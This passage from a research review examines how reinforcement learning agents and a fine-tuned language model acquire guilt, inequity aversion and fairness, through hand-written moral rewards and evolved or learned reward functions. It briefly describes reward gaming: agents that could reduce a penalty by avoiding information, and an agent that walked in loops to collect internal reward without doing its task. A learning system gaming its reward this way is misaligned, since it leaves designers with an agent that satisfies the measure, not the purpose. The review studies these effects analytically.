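Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. The fading total increases the effect of β. If 97.5 per cent of the total carried over at each step (a figure chosen for illustration), a single apple would count 40 times before it faded. An agent one apple ahead of everybody else would then eventually lose 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which is more than the apple was worth.

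Five agents played two games, and each agent saw only the part of the map around it. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody removes waste from an aquifer elsewhere. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that stays in the field eats the apples that others make possible. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

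| | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | When all five agents have it, two of them clean regularly and the group does well | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement, even when only one of the five has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that gets ahead by eating soon learns that cleaning is the quickest way to reduce its penalty, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Fines may drive an agent out of the field, but they don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to show restraint rather than do work. An agent's lead there depends on where the remaining apples are, which changes quickly, so a dislike of being ahead is a poor guide to how much to eat. A dislike of being behind gives an agent a reason to fine greedy neighbours. With an α of 5 and four other agents, each point of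 one rival's lead deducts 1.25 from an agent's reward, while issuing a fine deducts 1. Even without the enlarging effect of the fading totals, an agent one apple behind a single rival and well ahead of the rest therefore gains by fining that rival. The rivals learn to eat less, but Hughes and colleagues found that the fines wasted a huge amount of the group's reward.

Both effects vanished when the experimenters delayed the inequity signal. In these games greed brings apples now but scarcity much later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting greed to the later scarcity. The inequity term penalises greed immediately. This is useful for engineering, but it makes the experiments weaker evidence about social motives, because another well-timed penalty for overeating might also have worked in Harvest.

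### An averse agent among selfish ones

A simplified calculation by Hughes and colleagues helps explain why all five agents needed the dislike of being ahead. In a large group where a share *s* cooperates, cooperators earn *c* and defectors earn a larger amount *d*. A defector is ahead of the group average by *s*(*d* − *c*), so the penalty, weighted by β, reduces its reward to *d* − β*s*(*d* − *c*). Cooperating gives a higher reward only if β*s* is above 1. Even with an effective β of 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating.

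An agent averse to being ahead is usually behind when surrounded by selfish agents, so it receives no penalty and has no special reason to cooperate. When it gets ahead, it has a reason to clean, and the others eat the apples that result. Hughes and colleagues call such agents "quite exploitable". A single agent that dislikes being behind changes the others' behaviour in Harvest, but it loses reward with every fine it imposes, while the selfish agents share the benefit.

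Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simplified models of guilt and envy, though envy fits better than guilt. In a smaller test called Give apples, one player starts with twice as many apples as the other and can press a button that adds apples to the poorer player's room. Agents whose reward fell when they were ahead pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they had done nothing to make the other player poor. In Take apples, the poorer player can destroy the richer one's uneaten apples but gains no apples by doing so. Agents whose reward fell when they were behind did this, although the richer player had done them no wrong. An agent with both terms would fine a neighbour who got ahead by luck as readily as one who got ahead by greed, and would have no reason to punish a vandal who ended up with less than everybody else.

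### Guilt as letting someone down

A reward term for guilt needs to include what the agent's partner expected. The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg published one in 2007 for the kind of guilt that Chang and Smith describe. The agent loses θ × max(0, φ − *r*), where *r* is what the partner received, φ is what the partner expected, and θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. The agent can't observe φ because it depends on what the partner believes.

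Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a way to estimate φ. They used the stag hunt, in which two players get 40 points each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Each agent tracks the probability that its partner will hunt the stag and the probability that the partner expects the agent to do so. After every game, it learns what both players did. It also checks whether it could have predicted the partner's choice by assuming that the partner wanted only points, and it relies more on such predictions if they keep proving correct. The agent calculates φ from the two probabilities and the table of payoffs.

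Suppose an agent puts both probabilities at 0.8. The partner then expects 0.64 × 40 + 0.16 × 30 + 0.04 × 20 = 31.2 points. If the partner hunts hares, an agent without guilt does better to hunt hares too, because it gets 20 points instead of nothing. A guilt-averse agent values hunting hares at 20 − 11.2θ, because the partner gets 20 points, 11.2 fewer than expected. It values hunting the stag at −1.2θ, because the partner gets 30 points, 1.2 fewer than expected. It therefore hunts the stag if θ is above 2. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough guilt and high enough expectations, hunting the stag together is the only stable pair of pure choices.

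In one experiment, θ was 200. An agent this sensitive will hunt the stag beside a hare hunter, and earn nothing, as soon as it estimates that its partner expects more than 20.1 points. Low expectations remove the guilt. If the agent gives both probabilities the same value, between zero and one third, φ falls below 20, and hunting hares beside another hare hunter produces no guilt. Agents that updated their beliefs about the partner's expectations cooperated more than agents that didn't, and the gap was largest when both players started out unlikely to cooperate.

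Nguyen and colleagues also tested agents that had to walk to the animals on a small grid. When agents started near the hares, selfish learners settled on hares early in training. Inequity-averse agents learned to hunt the stag, guilt-averse agents learned it faster, and guilt-averse agents that also updated their beliefs were fastest. One likely reason guilt aversion led to faster learning is that two agents that each catch a hare have equal scores, so inequity aversion deducts nothing from their rewards. Guilt aversion still deducts something if the partner had expected the stag.

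The stag hunt is an easy test, however, because even a selfish agent prefers to hunt the stag if it trusts its partner. Guilt only has to overcome mistrust. The prisoner's dilemma would be a harder test, because a selfish agent gains by defecting even when it trusts its partner to cooperate.

### Moral rewards in pairs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs one point higher than those in this report's example. They gave agents rewards based on moral theories and paired every type with every other for 10,000 rounds, repeating each pairing 100 times. Each agent saw only the two moves from the previous round.

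| Agent | Reward in each round | With a selfish agent | With its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Its own points | Both defect | Both defect |
| **Utilitarian** | Both players' points added together | It cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting on a player who cooperated last round, otherwise 0 | It cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate |
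| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | It cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate |
| **Equality** | 1 minus the gap in points divided by the total | Both defect | Both defect in half the runs |

A utilitarian agent cooperates with a defector because this raises the joint total from 4 points to 5. The equality agent protects itself better, but only because it gets the same reward for equal outcomes, good or bad. Its reward is 1 whether both players get 3 points or both get 2. With longer training, it moved slowly towards cooperation. A sixth type, an equal mix of equality and kindness, behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, and selfish agents exploited it just as much.

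The deontological agent never defected against a defector, although its rule allows it to. Its reward against a defector is zero whichever move it makes, so the reward function doesn't favour forgiveness. The learning algorithm's estimates for the two moves should therefore stay exactly equal, and the agent presumably kept cooperating because of the way the program breaks ties.

Exploitation was less common in the other two games, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish agents exploited the cooperative types in a little over half the runs. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative types earned 1 point a round against a selfish agent, when defecting would have earned them 2. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) set a higher standard for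 agents that meet strangers, which should both cooperate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation, and none of these rewards reliably produced both behaviors.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used some of the same rewards to fine-tune (further train) Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. The prompt described the prisoner's dilemma as a table of points, without naming the game, and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2". Most of the training was against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

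The model rewarded only for its own points learned to defect. The model given the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate, and the one given the deontological reward almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. A model rewarded for its own points in the first half of training and given a moral reward in the second half unlearned some of its selfishness. When tested afterwards, it played much like a model trained only on the moral reward.

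The selfish model is a weak baseline. Against a tit-for-tat opponent over many rounds, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 1 by steadily defecting. The selfish model didn't learn to cooperate, which suggests that it learned little about rewards beyond the current round. Comparing the moral models with it therefore can't show how they differ from an agent that cooperates out of far-sighted self-interest.

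Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new labels for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated in almost every situation, including a game in which defecting would have produced a larger joint total. A model that had acquired the utilitarian motive written into its reward would have defected in that game, but this one had learned that cooperating earns reward. Swapping the meanings of the two training labels also changed the models' behaviour, so they had learned something about the words "action1" and "action2" as well as about the payoffs.

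The deontological model mostly defected after its opponent had defected, while the simpler agent with the same rule had kept cooperating. The rule doesn't specify what to do in this case, and the two learning systems developed opposite behaviors. A designer who wrote such a reward term would have to test what the agent does in situations the term doesn't cover.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

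*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games in this work are too alike to prove that a moral principle has transferred. It trains models on both the decision and the reasoning that leads to it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses no reward. It calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for a player with the kind of morality Alger and Weibull describe, and trains GPT-4o to copy them. That method can teach a model what a moral player would do, but the model never receives a penalty that it could learn to avoid without acting as a moral player would.

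*Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports transfer to tasks less like the training games. Its model trained only on games with numbers and no moral language, then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This worked only when the training games were repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and when their complexity suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games, the type Tennant and colleagues used, didn't produce the effect. The result makes it more plausible that a written reward can instil a general disposition. But the drop in harmful actions could come from general caution, and isn't by itself evidence of anything like guilt.

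### From the behaviour back to the motive

In all the experiments that use rewards, the designer chose what the agent should dislike, and the agent learned to avoid it. Success shows that the reward term is enough to produce the behaviour in a particular game with a particular learning algorithm. It isn't evidence that the term would arise by itself, and Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolving agents would acquire inequity aversion.

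Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that add λ times the average reward of the others to their own reward, where a negative λ means spite. They prove that watching one group isn't enough to determine each agent's own reward, even if the observer knows every λ. For example, a cook who always chops onions for another may care about the other cook or may simply like chopping. If the first cook keeps chopping onions for a new companion who hates them, a liking for chopping becomes the more plausible explanation. They also show that watching each agent in at least two sufficiently different groups can distinguish between such explanations. Their method could test whether training on a utilitarian reward has produced concern for the other player or only a habit of cooperating.

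### Access to other agents' payoffs

The inequity and utilitarian terms both require other agents' rewards, which a game program can supply exactly. Nguyen and colleagues' agents also know the partner's payoff table, and after each game they receive information from the program on whether the partner's behaviour counted as cooperative. Outside a game, an agent has no such table and would have to estimate how well others are doing from what they say and do. It also couldn't assume that a good is worth the same to everyone, as an apple is in Cleanup.

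Designers can avoid part of the problem by using others' payoffs only during training. A language model trained in a simulator no longer needs its reward function once training ends. This doesn't work for an agent that keeps learning after its release, because its reward must then come from estimates. An agent penalised for its estimate of someone's distress can reduce the penalty by helping or by avoiding finding out, much as Byrnes says people look away from suffering. The agents in these experiments couldn't reduce the penalty by looking away, because the program calculated it from the true scores.

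Tennant and colleagues point out that the deontological reward requires only a memory of the other player's last move. But it also depends on the game's rules defining that move as cooperation or defection, so the grounding problem arises again outside a game.

### Whether any agent passed the last-round test

None of these experiments included the last-round test. The agents in the 2023 study saw only the previous moves, and the language model's prompt didn't include the number of rounds remaining, so neither could identify the last round. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varies whether language models are told when a ten-round game will end, but it uses off-the-shelf models without a hand-written moral reward.

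Cooperation can't influence what a random opponent does next, so the models that cooperated with one couldn't get better treatment later by doing so. They had no way of knowing this, however, and may have carried over a habit from training against tit-for-tat.

Hughes and colleagues' Dictate apples game is closer still. One player starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends the ones it hasn't eaten to a player in another room, who can do nothing in return. Selfish agents didn't press the button. Agents with a dislike of being ahead pressed it, although doing so could only reduce their own supply. This rules out fear of retaliation, but it suggests a dislike of inequality rather than guilt, since the giver hadn't harmed anyone.

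For most of these rewards, the result of the last-round test can be calculated without running it. In the report's prisoner's dilemma, an inequity-averse agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3β by defecting, so it passes if β is above one third. With a β of 0.05 and no fading totals to enlarge its effect, the agent fails. A utilitarian agent always passes. An agent rewarded for points that also lost 3 points for breaking the deontological rule would pass against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. Running the test would mainly check whether the agent had learned what its reward function implies.

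Making amends after an accident would be more revealing, but none of these experiments let an agent do so. The deontological reward penalises the offence but doesn't reward repairing it. A utilitarian agent would help its victim no more than anyone else in equal need. The guilt-averse agent is the best candidate, because if it could hand over points before the final count, it would do so whenever θ was above 1, until the partner had as many as expected. But Nguyen and colleagues' version of the term would also make it compensate for shortfalls that were nobody's fault, or the partner's own. In the worked stag hunt example, the agent that hunts the stag gives up everything so that a hare-hunting partner can have 30 points, and it still incurs a guilt penalty because the partner expected 1.2 more.

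## Experiments that evolve or learn the reward function

To find out whether a guilt penalty would appear without a designer adding it, researchers have to search over reward functions in an outer loop rather than fix one in advance.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search should look for. The researcher chooses a learning agent *A*, a search space *R* of possible reward functions, a distribution *P* of environments, and a fitness function *F* that scores whole lifetimes. In a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues write the optimal reward function as

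*r*ₒₚₜ = arg max over *r* ∈ *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩ and *E* ∼ *P*

Here *E* is a random environment from *P*, *h* is everything that happens while the agent lives in *E* and learns from *r*, and 𝔼 is the average over many such lifetimes. As an algorithm, the search works like this:

1. Take one reward function from *R*.
2. Pick an environment at random and let a newborn agent live there for a full lifetime, learning from that reward function.
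3. Score the lifetime with *F*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the scores.
5. Do the same for every other reward function in *R*, and keep the one with the highest average.

The agent never learns from *F*, but Singh and colleagues include fitness-based rewards in *R*, which give the agent more reward whenever its fitness rises. The best function in *R* therefore does at least as well as these, and the experiments show that it can do much better.

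In the first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with walls. One corner has food and another has water, and the locations differ from one lifetime to the next. A meal stops the agent being hungry for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

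| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty, although fitness counts only meals. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but agents penalised too heavily for thirst kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

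An agent rewarded only for meals could eventually learn to drink, since drinking makes meals possible. But its learning algorithm passes value back only one step per trip, so if the water is ten steps from the food, the agent has to make the trip about ten times before any of the meal's value reaches the drink. The thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

The second experiment put food in two closed boxes. The food escaped one step after the agent opened a box, so the agent had to eat at once. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less whenever a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which a human observer might call play, and when food appeared they already knew how to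 get it.

### Two reasons for reward to differ from fitness

Both results depend on the agent's limits. An agent that could work out the best way to act from the start would gain nothing from a dislike of thirst. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can compensate for such limits.

Guilt could compensate for short-sightedness. Suppose an agent plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a grim trigger and values each future round at 40 per cent of the one before. Without guilt, it defects in the first round and finishes with 12 points. With a penalty of *g* for defecting on a cooperator, defecting in the ninth round is worth 3 − *g* + 0.4, and waiting to defect in the tenth is worth 2 + 0.4(3 − *g*), so the agent waits if *g* is above one third. The same threshold applies in every earlier round.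 If the penalty is between one third and 1, the agent cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the last and finishes with 21 points. If it is above 1, the agent cooperates in all ten rounds and finishes with 20.

A search that evaluated these agents by their points would therefore settle on a guilt penalty large enough to correct their short-sightedness but too small for them to pass the last-round test. The test would not detect the penalty even though it is part of their reward function.

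The other reason for reward to differ from fitness is that an agent's reward can change how other agents behave. The vengeful shopkeeper in the entry game did well because rivals could see its temper and stayed away, which would benefit even a perfect reasoner. Singh and colleagues' agents live alone, so their search could not have found a reward of this kind.

### Searches with more to choose from

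Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because each reward function was a short list of numbers. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead represented each reward function as a small computer program and used genetic programming to breed new programs from the most successful ones. On the food-and-water problem, his programs outperformed the best reward from the exhaustive search, even with the same two inputs, hunger and thirst. They did slightly better when he added the agent's position on the grid as a third input.

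Niekum also added two or four random-number inputs. These slowed progress relatively little, so the search could evidently learn to ignore irrelevant information. A researcher studying social drives could therefore give a search many facts about other agents without deciding in advance which ones should count. But genetic programming can't make up for a missing input. If nothing in the input records whether another agent has been harmed, no program can penalise that harm.

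Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for a connection with emotion. Their agents hunted prey on a grid but could perceive only part of their situation. The candidate reward functions combined quantities such as how often the agent had visited a place, the value it assigned to an action and its estimated distance from a goal. Genetic programming then selected the functions whose agents caught the most prey. Sequeira and colleagues reduced the winners to five signals:

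| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **Fitness** | The external reward the agent expects from an action |
| **Value** | The long-term reward it expects from that action |
| **Advantage** | How good the action is compared with the best one available |
| **Predictability** | How likely the action is to lead to a particular situation |
| **Novelty** | How unfamiliar the situation is |

In a second set of tests, based on the game Pac-Man, rewards built from these five signals guided agents better than the external reward did. Sequeira and colleagues also found correspondences between the signals and the main dimensions of appraisal in human emotion: novelty, pleasantness, relevance to one's motives, power to cope, and a social dimension.

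I think that is weak evidence about emotions, because dimensions as broad as novelty and pleasantness would match many useful summaries of an agent's experience. Also, none of the five signals refers to another agent.

In related work, the researchers chose the components of the reward themselves. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built reward features from four appraisal dimensions. In *Emerging Social Awareness*, Sequeira, Melo and colleagues studied agents that shared resources and whose reward could depend on whether they were considerate to others. In *The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva let self-interested agents exchange social signals that changed their rewards. These rewards are social, but the researchers decided what counted as considerate and how signals affected reward.

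Non-social signals may not be enough to make agents take an interest in each other. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) simulated an experiment in which two participants can sense each other only by touch. Agents rewarded for curiosity alone developed no preference for interacting with their partner, but agents with hand-written rewards for reciprocal understanding did. Those rewards included ones for imitating and influencing the partner. The result counts against the idea that curiosity is enough to make agents social, but less against Cannell, who also expects agents to seek empowerment, because a reward for influencing one's partner is a narrow form of empowerment.

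### Evolving a reward that depends on others

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) searched for reward functions for agents that affect each other in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They used Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested inequity aversion. Five agents again played together, for 1,000 steps at a time.

Each agent's reward was its own apples, minus any losses from fines, plus an intrinsic reward *u*. A very small neural network, the reward network, calculated *u* from a list *f* of five numbers, one for each player:

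*u* = *v*₁ max(0, *w*₁·*f* + *b*₁) + *v*₂ max(0, *w*₂·*f* + *b*₂)

The network has two nodes. Each node multiplies the five numbers by its weights *w*, adds them up with a constant *b*, and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ determine whether the results count as pleasant or unpleasant. In the retrospective version, the inputs were fading totals like those Hughes and colleagues had used, with 97.5 per cent carried over at each step. In the prospective version, they were each player's own estimate of the reward it would get.

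The inner loop trained a larger network, the policy network, to choose actions that increased total reward. The outer loop adjusted the 14 numbers in the reward network. Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and ran 500 games in parallel. After a trial period of 4 million steps, the outer loop began copying the fitter networks and making small random changes to the copies. Fitness depended on apples and fines but not on *u*, so an agent couldn't become fitter just by evolving a reward that was easy to earn. Unlike an animal, a copied agent inherited the skills its predecessor had learned.

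Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing who played together. Random matching picked five agents by chance. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. Agents ranked as more cooperative if they had spent more steps cleaning in Cleanup, or had collected less than the average in Harvest.

They also compared two ways of assigning reward networks. With individual networks, each agent had its own, and the search judged the network by that agent's score. With a shared network, all five players in a game used the same one, and the search judged it by the group's total. The networks in the table used the retrospective inputs:

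| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Random | 0 in total | 400 in total |
| **None** | Assortative | No improvement | No improvement |
| **Individual** | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| **Individual** | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| **Shared** | Random | As high as with individual networks and assortative matching | The same |

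A group in Harvest scores 400 if everyone eats as fast as possible. Groups with shared networks did as well as those with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues wrote by hand. The prospective inputs generally led to lower and less stable scores, probably because agents had to learn to predict their own rewards before those predictions were useful to the others.

### Why random matching fails

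Suppose one agent's cleaning produces 10 extra apples, which the five players share equally, and the cleaner misses 5 apples it could have eaten in that time. Each player gains 2 apples from the cleaning, but the cleaner also gives up 5. An agent whose individual reward network makes it clean therefore ends up 3 apples worse off than if it had not cleaned, given the same other players.

Under random matching, cleaners are no more likely than non-cleaners to have cleaners as partners. On average they finish 3 apples behind non-cleaners, so the outer loop replaces their reward networks with selfish ones, even though a group of five cleaners would get 5 apples each and a group of five non-cleaners would get none.

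Assortative matching puts the cleaners together, so they score 5 while the others score 0, as the theorems on assortment would lead one to expect. But matching alone did not help agents without a reward network. The most likely reason is that cleaning in one game only gets an agent better partners in the next, and the agent learns only from rewards in the current game.

Random matching was less damaging in Harvest, perhaps because a single agent there can restrain greedy neighbours by fining them, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Groups with individual networks did impose more fines than groups with retrospective shared networks.

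Another solution is to give all five agents in a game the same reward network, so that agents with a selfish network can't exploit agents with a generous one. A network that leads them to clean scores 25, while one that makes them selfish scores 0. Wang and colleagues compare a shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well.

This makes the result less surprising. The search favored concern for the group because it scored each shared network on the group's total, and such concern was easy to find because the search space included networks that reward an agent for everyone's apples. The experiment shows that an outer loop can find such a reward and that agents can learn from it, but not that the reward would survive among selfish rivals. Agents trained this way might be as easy to exploit as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents were in Cleanup.

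### What the network rewarded

The reward network could have evolved a form of inequity aversion, with one node measuring how far the agent is ahead of the others and a second measuring how far it is behind. To do this, each node needs weights of opposite sign for the agent's own total and the others' totals.

In Cleanup, by contrast, the search found mostly arbitrary but positive weights inside the nodes, and one of the two outer weights was close to zero. That leaves a single node that adds up the players' rewards, and that sum doesn't show who is ahead. Wang and colleagues concluded that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. This resembles the pleasant half of Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, except that it doesn't distinguish between friends and enemies.

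In Harvest, the two outer weights were large and had opposite signs. A network like that can reward moderate eating and penalise overeating. For example, if *T* is the group's recent total, the reward 0.1 × max(0, *T*) − 0.3 × max(0, *T* − 20) rises to 2 when *T* is 20 and falls back to zero when *T* is 30. Wang and colleagues think the more complex reward may have been necessary to stop agents from overexploiting the apples. Opposite signs could also produce a comparison between players, so the weights don't rule out something like inequity aversion.

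The final shares don't show whether the agents disliked inequality, because restraint alone can produce equal shares. Groups with retrospective shared networks divided the apples very equally in Harvest. In Cleanup, shares tended to be less equal even when the group did well, probably because some agents cleaned while others ate.

### Moods that evolve under punishment

In all these searches, a central procedure ranks the agents and selects which to copy. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without such a procedure. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn during their lives, and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. Rewards that help a population grow should therefore spread without a predefined fitness score. The simulation covered rewards for food and movement, not social ones.

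In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) also relied on births and deaths, but their agents evolved moods instead of rewards. The agents didn't learn during their lives, so the experiment had only the outer, evolutionary loop. It is still relevant here because Anagnou and colleagues tried not to build the result into the model. They criticise models of guilt, including the one by Cimpeanu and colleagues, for specifying in advance what guilt does and leaving only whether agents have it to evolution.

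The population starts at 100 agents, which eat from a common stock. The stock refills by an average of 10 units a step, varying between 0 and 20. An agent uses 0.1 units of energy per round, dies if its energy falls below zero, and has a child when its energy passes 10. Its mood is a single number that eight stimuli can raise or lower. These include hunger, recent gains in energy, injury from punishment, the sight of others being punished, and a dummy stimulus with no connection to anything.

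Mood then affects how much the agent eats. If its usual bite is 0.5 units and its mood is −1, a link of −0.3 between mood and eating makes it take 0.8 units, and a link of +0.3 makes it take 0.2. The size and sign of this link evolve, as do those of the links from each stimulus to mood. Anagnou and colleagues ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times, with 2,000 steps per run.

In the competition version, agents affected each other only by eating from the same food stock. They evolved to eat more when in a bad mood, meaning that they had been losing energy. Populations grew while food was plentiful, then depleted the stock and collapsed.

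In the punishment version, each agent could look at what the previous ten had eaten and punish any that took more than it would tolerate. Punishment removed 0.6 units of energy from the target and 0.06 from the punisher. Agents in a bad mood evolved to eat less. An agent losing energy has often just been punished for eating too much, so eating less protects it from more punishment.

Anagnou and colleagues tested the link by artificially raising every agent's mood, and the agents in the punishment version then ate more on average. They conclude that agents also ate less on seeing others punished, but they describe the relevant correlation as negative in one place and positive in another. Punishment helped the group less than the change in mood might suggest. Only some populations avoided collapse, and these stayed very small because punishment used so much energy.

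Fear of punishment explains the agents' restraint better than remorse does. A loss of energy triggers the restraint whether the agent has been greedy or the food has run out. None of the eight stimuli indicates that an agent has taken too much or that its eating has harmed anyone. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that a shared response to bad moods could later allow agents to restrain each other with signals, such as shouting, instead of physical punishment. They haven't yet tested whether such signals would evolve.

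### A reward learned from a caregiver

Upbringing, like evolution, could produce a reward that nobody wrote down. Children keep many of the values their parents taught them through praise and scolding, even after they leave home. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, usually abandons a behaviour once the reward for it stops.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) designed an agent that keeps a caregiver's reward after the caregiver leaves. In their basic task, the agent moves around a small grid with obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches a green square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds, and a standard agent soon stops going to the square.

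The new agent has a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver is present. Once the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of those rewards. The agent's total reward is

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

where *R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, *R*ₛ the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ the network's prediction of it. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when it is absent. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

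The agent might only have kept a habit after the caregiver left, so Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and tested them with five. Agents that went on learning from their internal reward did significantly better than agents whose behaviour was fixed once the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. An agent that finds new ways to reach the same end has something closer to a motive than to a habit.

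The method also worked for helping. In another version of the task, a boulder blocked a second agent's path to the square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the second agent got there. With the internal reward, the learner kept moving boulders out of the way after the caregiver had gone, including on grids it hadn't seen before. It gained no outside reward for this and couldn't expect any later. This is similar to passing the last-round test, but it is evidence of helpfulness, not guilt, because the learner hadn't put the boulder there.

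The caregiver's choice of what to reward strongly affects what the learner comes to value. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since the job is then done. The learner would then come to value moving boulders for its own sake. A child praised for saying sorry could likewise learn to value apologies without caring whether they help anyone.

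The agent also needs enough experience with its caregiver. When the network was trained on a twelfth of the usual data, its predictions were inconsistent, and the agent learned to walk in loops that earned more and more internal reward without reaching the square.

These results fit Byrnes's view that unrewarded desires fade, since the standard agent's did. The second network prevents this fading. Like the circuit Byrnes proposes for imprinting in geese, it learns from a temporary signal and then keeps its settings. A designer could build in this one mechanism and leave the content of an agent's values to its upbringing. If a caregiver penalised harm and rewarded repair, the agent might develop something like guilt, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner didn't try this.

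### Whether any search has found guilt, revenge or fairness

None of these searches found guilt. Wang and colleagues' reward network couldn't have expressed it, because its inputs recorded how much each player received but not who was responsible. The inputs were the same whether a neighbour had little because of the agent's greed or because of bad luck. Guilt over a partner's disappointment also requires information about what the partner expected and what it got. The prospective inputs gave a version of the first and the retrospective inputs gave the second, but no network received both.

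A fairer test wouldn't need a much larger network. Let *d* be 1 if the agent has just defected and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 if its partner cooperated and 0 otherwise. A single node that calculates max(0, *d* + *c* − 1) gives 1 when the agent has defected on a cooperator and 0 otherwise. With a negative outer weight, that node is the guilt penalty from the prisoner's dilemma. A researcher could provide *d* and *c* among a dozen irrelevant inputs, as Niekum did, and see whether the search combined them. If the researcher provided a ready-made input for "harmed a cooperator", the search would have only one number left to find. The game would also need accidents and a way to make amends.

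The searches didn't find revenge either. Agents could fine each other in Wang and colleagues' games, but their reward networks had no input for who had fined whom. The networks also applied the same weights throughout a game, so they couldn't start rewarding an agent for another player's losses after that player had wronged it. Anagnou and colleagues' agents came closer, since they could punish greedy neighbours and evolution could adjust their tolerance. But the researchers built in both the punishment and the rule that greed triggers it. Agents in a good mood also punished more on average, and those that had been losing energy punished less, whereas an agent seeking revenge should punish more after being hurt.

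Of the three, fairness comes closest to a positive result. Wang and colleagues' search space included a simple form of inequity aversion, and their agents performed as well as agents with a hand-written version. In Cleanup, however, the evolved network seems to reward other agents' gains instead of penalising inequality between agents. Hughes and colleagues had left open whether evolving agents would acquire inequity aversion. This search suggests that they won't necessarily do so, even when it is available and would work. None of these searches used an ultimatum game, where a dislike of small shares would have changed what an agent was offered.

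The search space would be harder to describe if a language model proposed the candidate reward functions. Its training data includes much human writing about guilt, revenge and fairness, so it might produce a guilt penalty on its first attempt. If the search kept the penalty, that would show that the penalty improved fitness in that game, but the idea would have come from people.

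## Reduced guilt in psychopathy and after frontal brain damage

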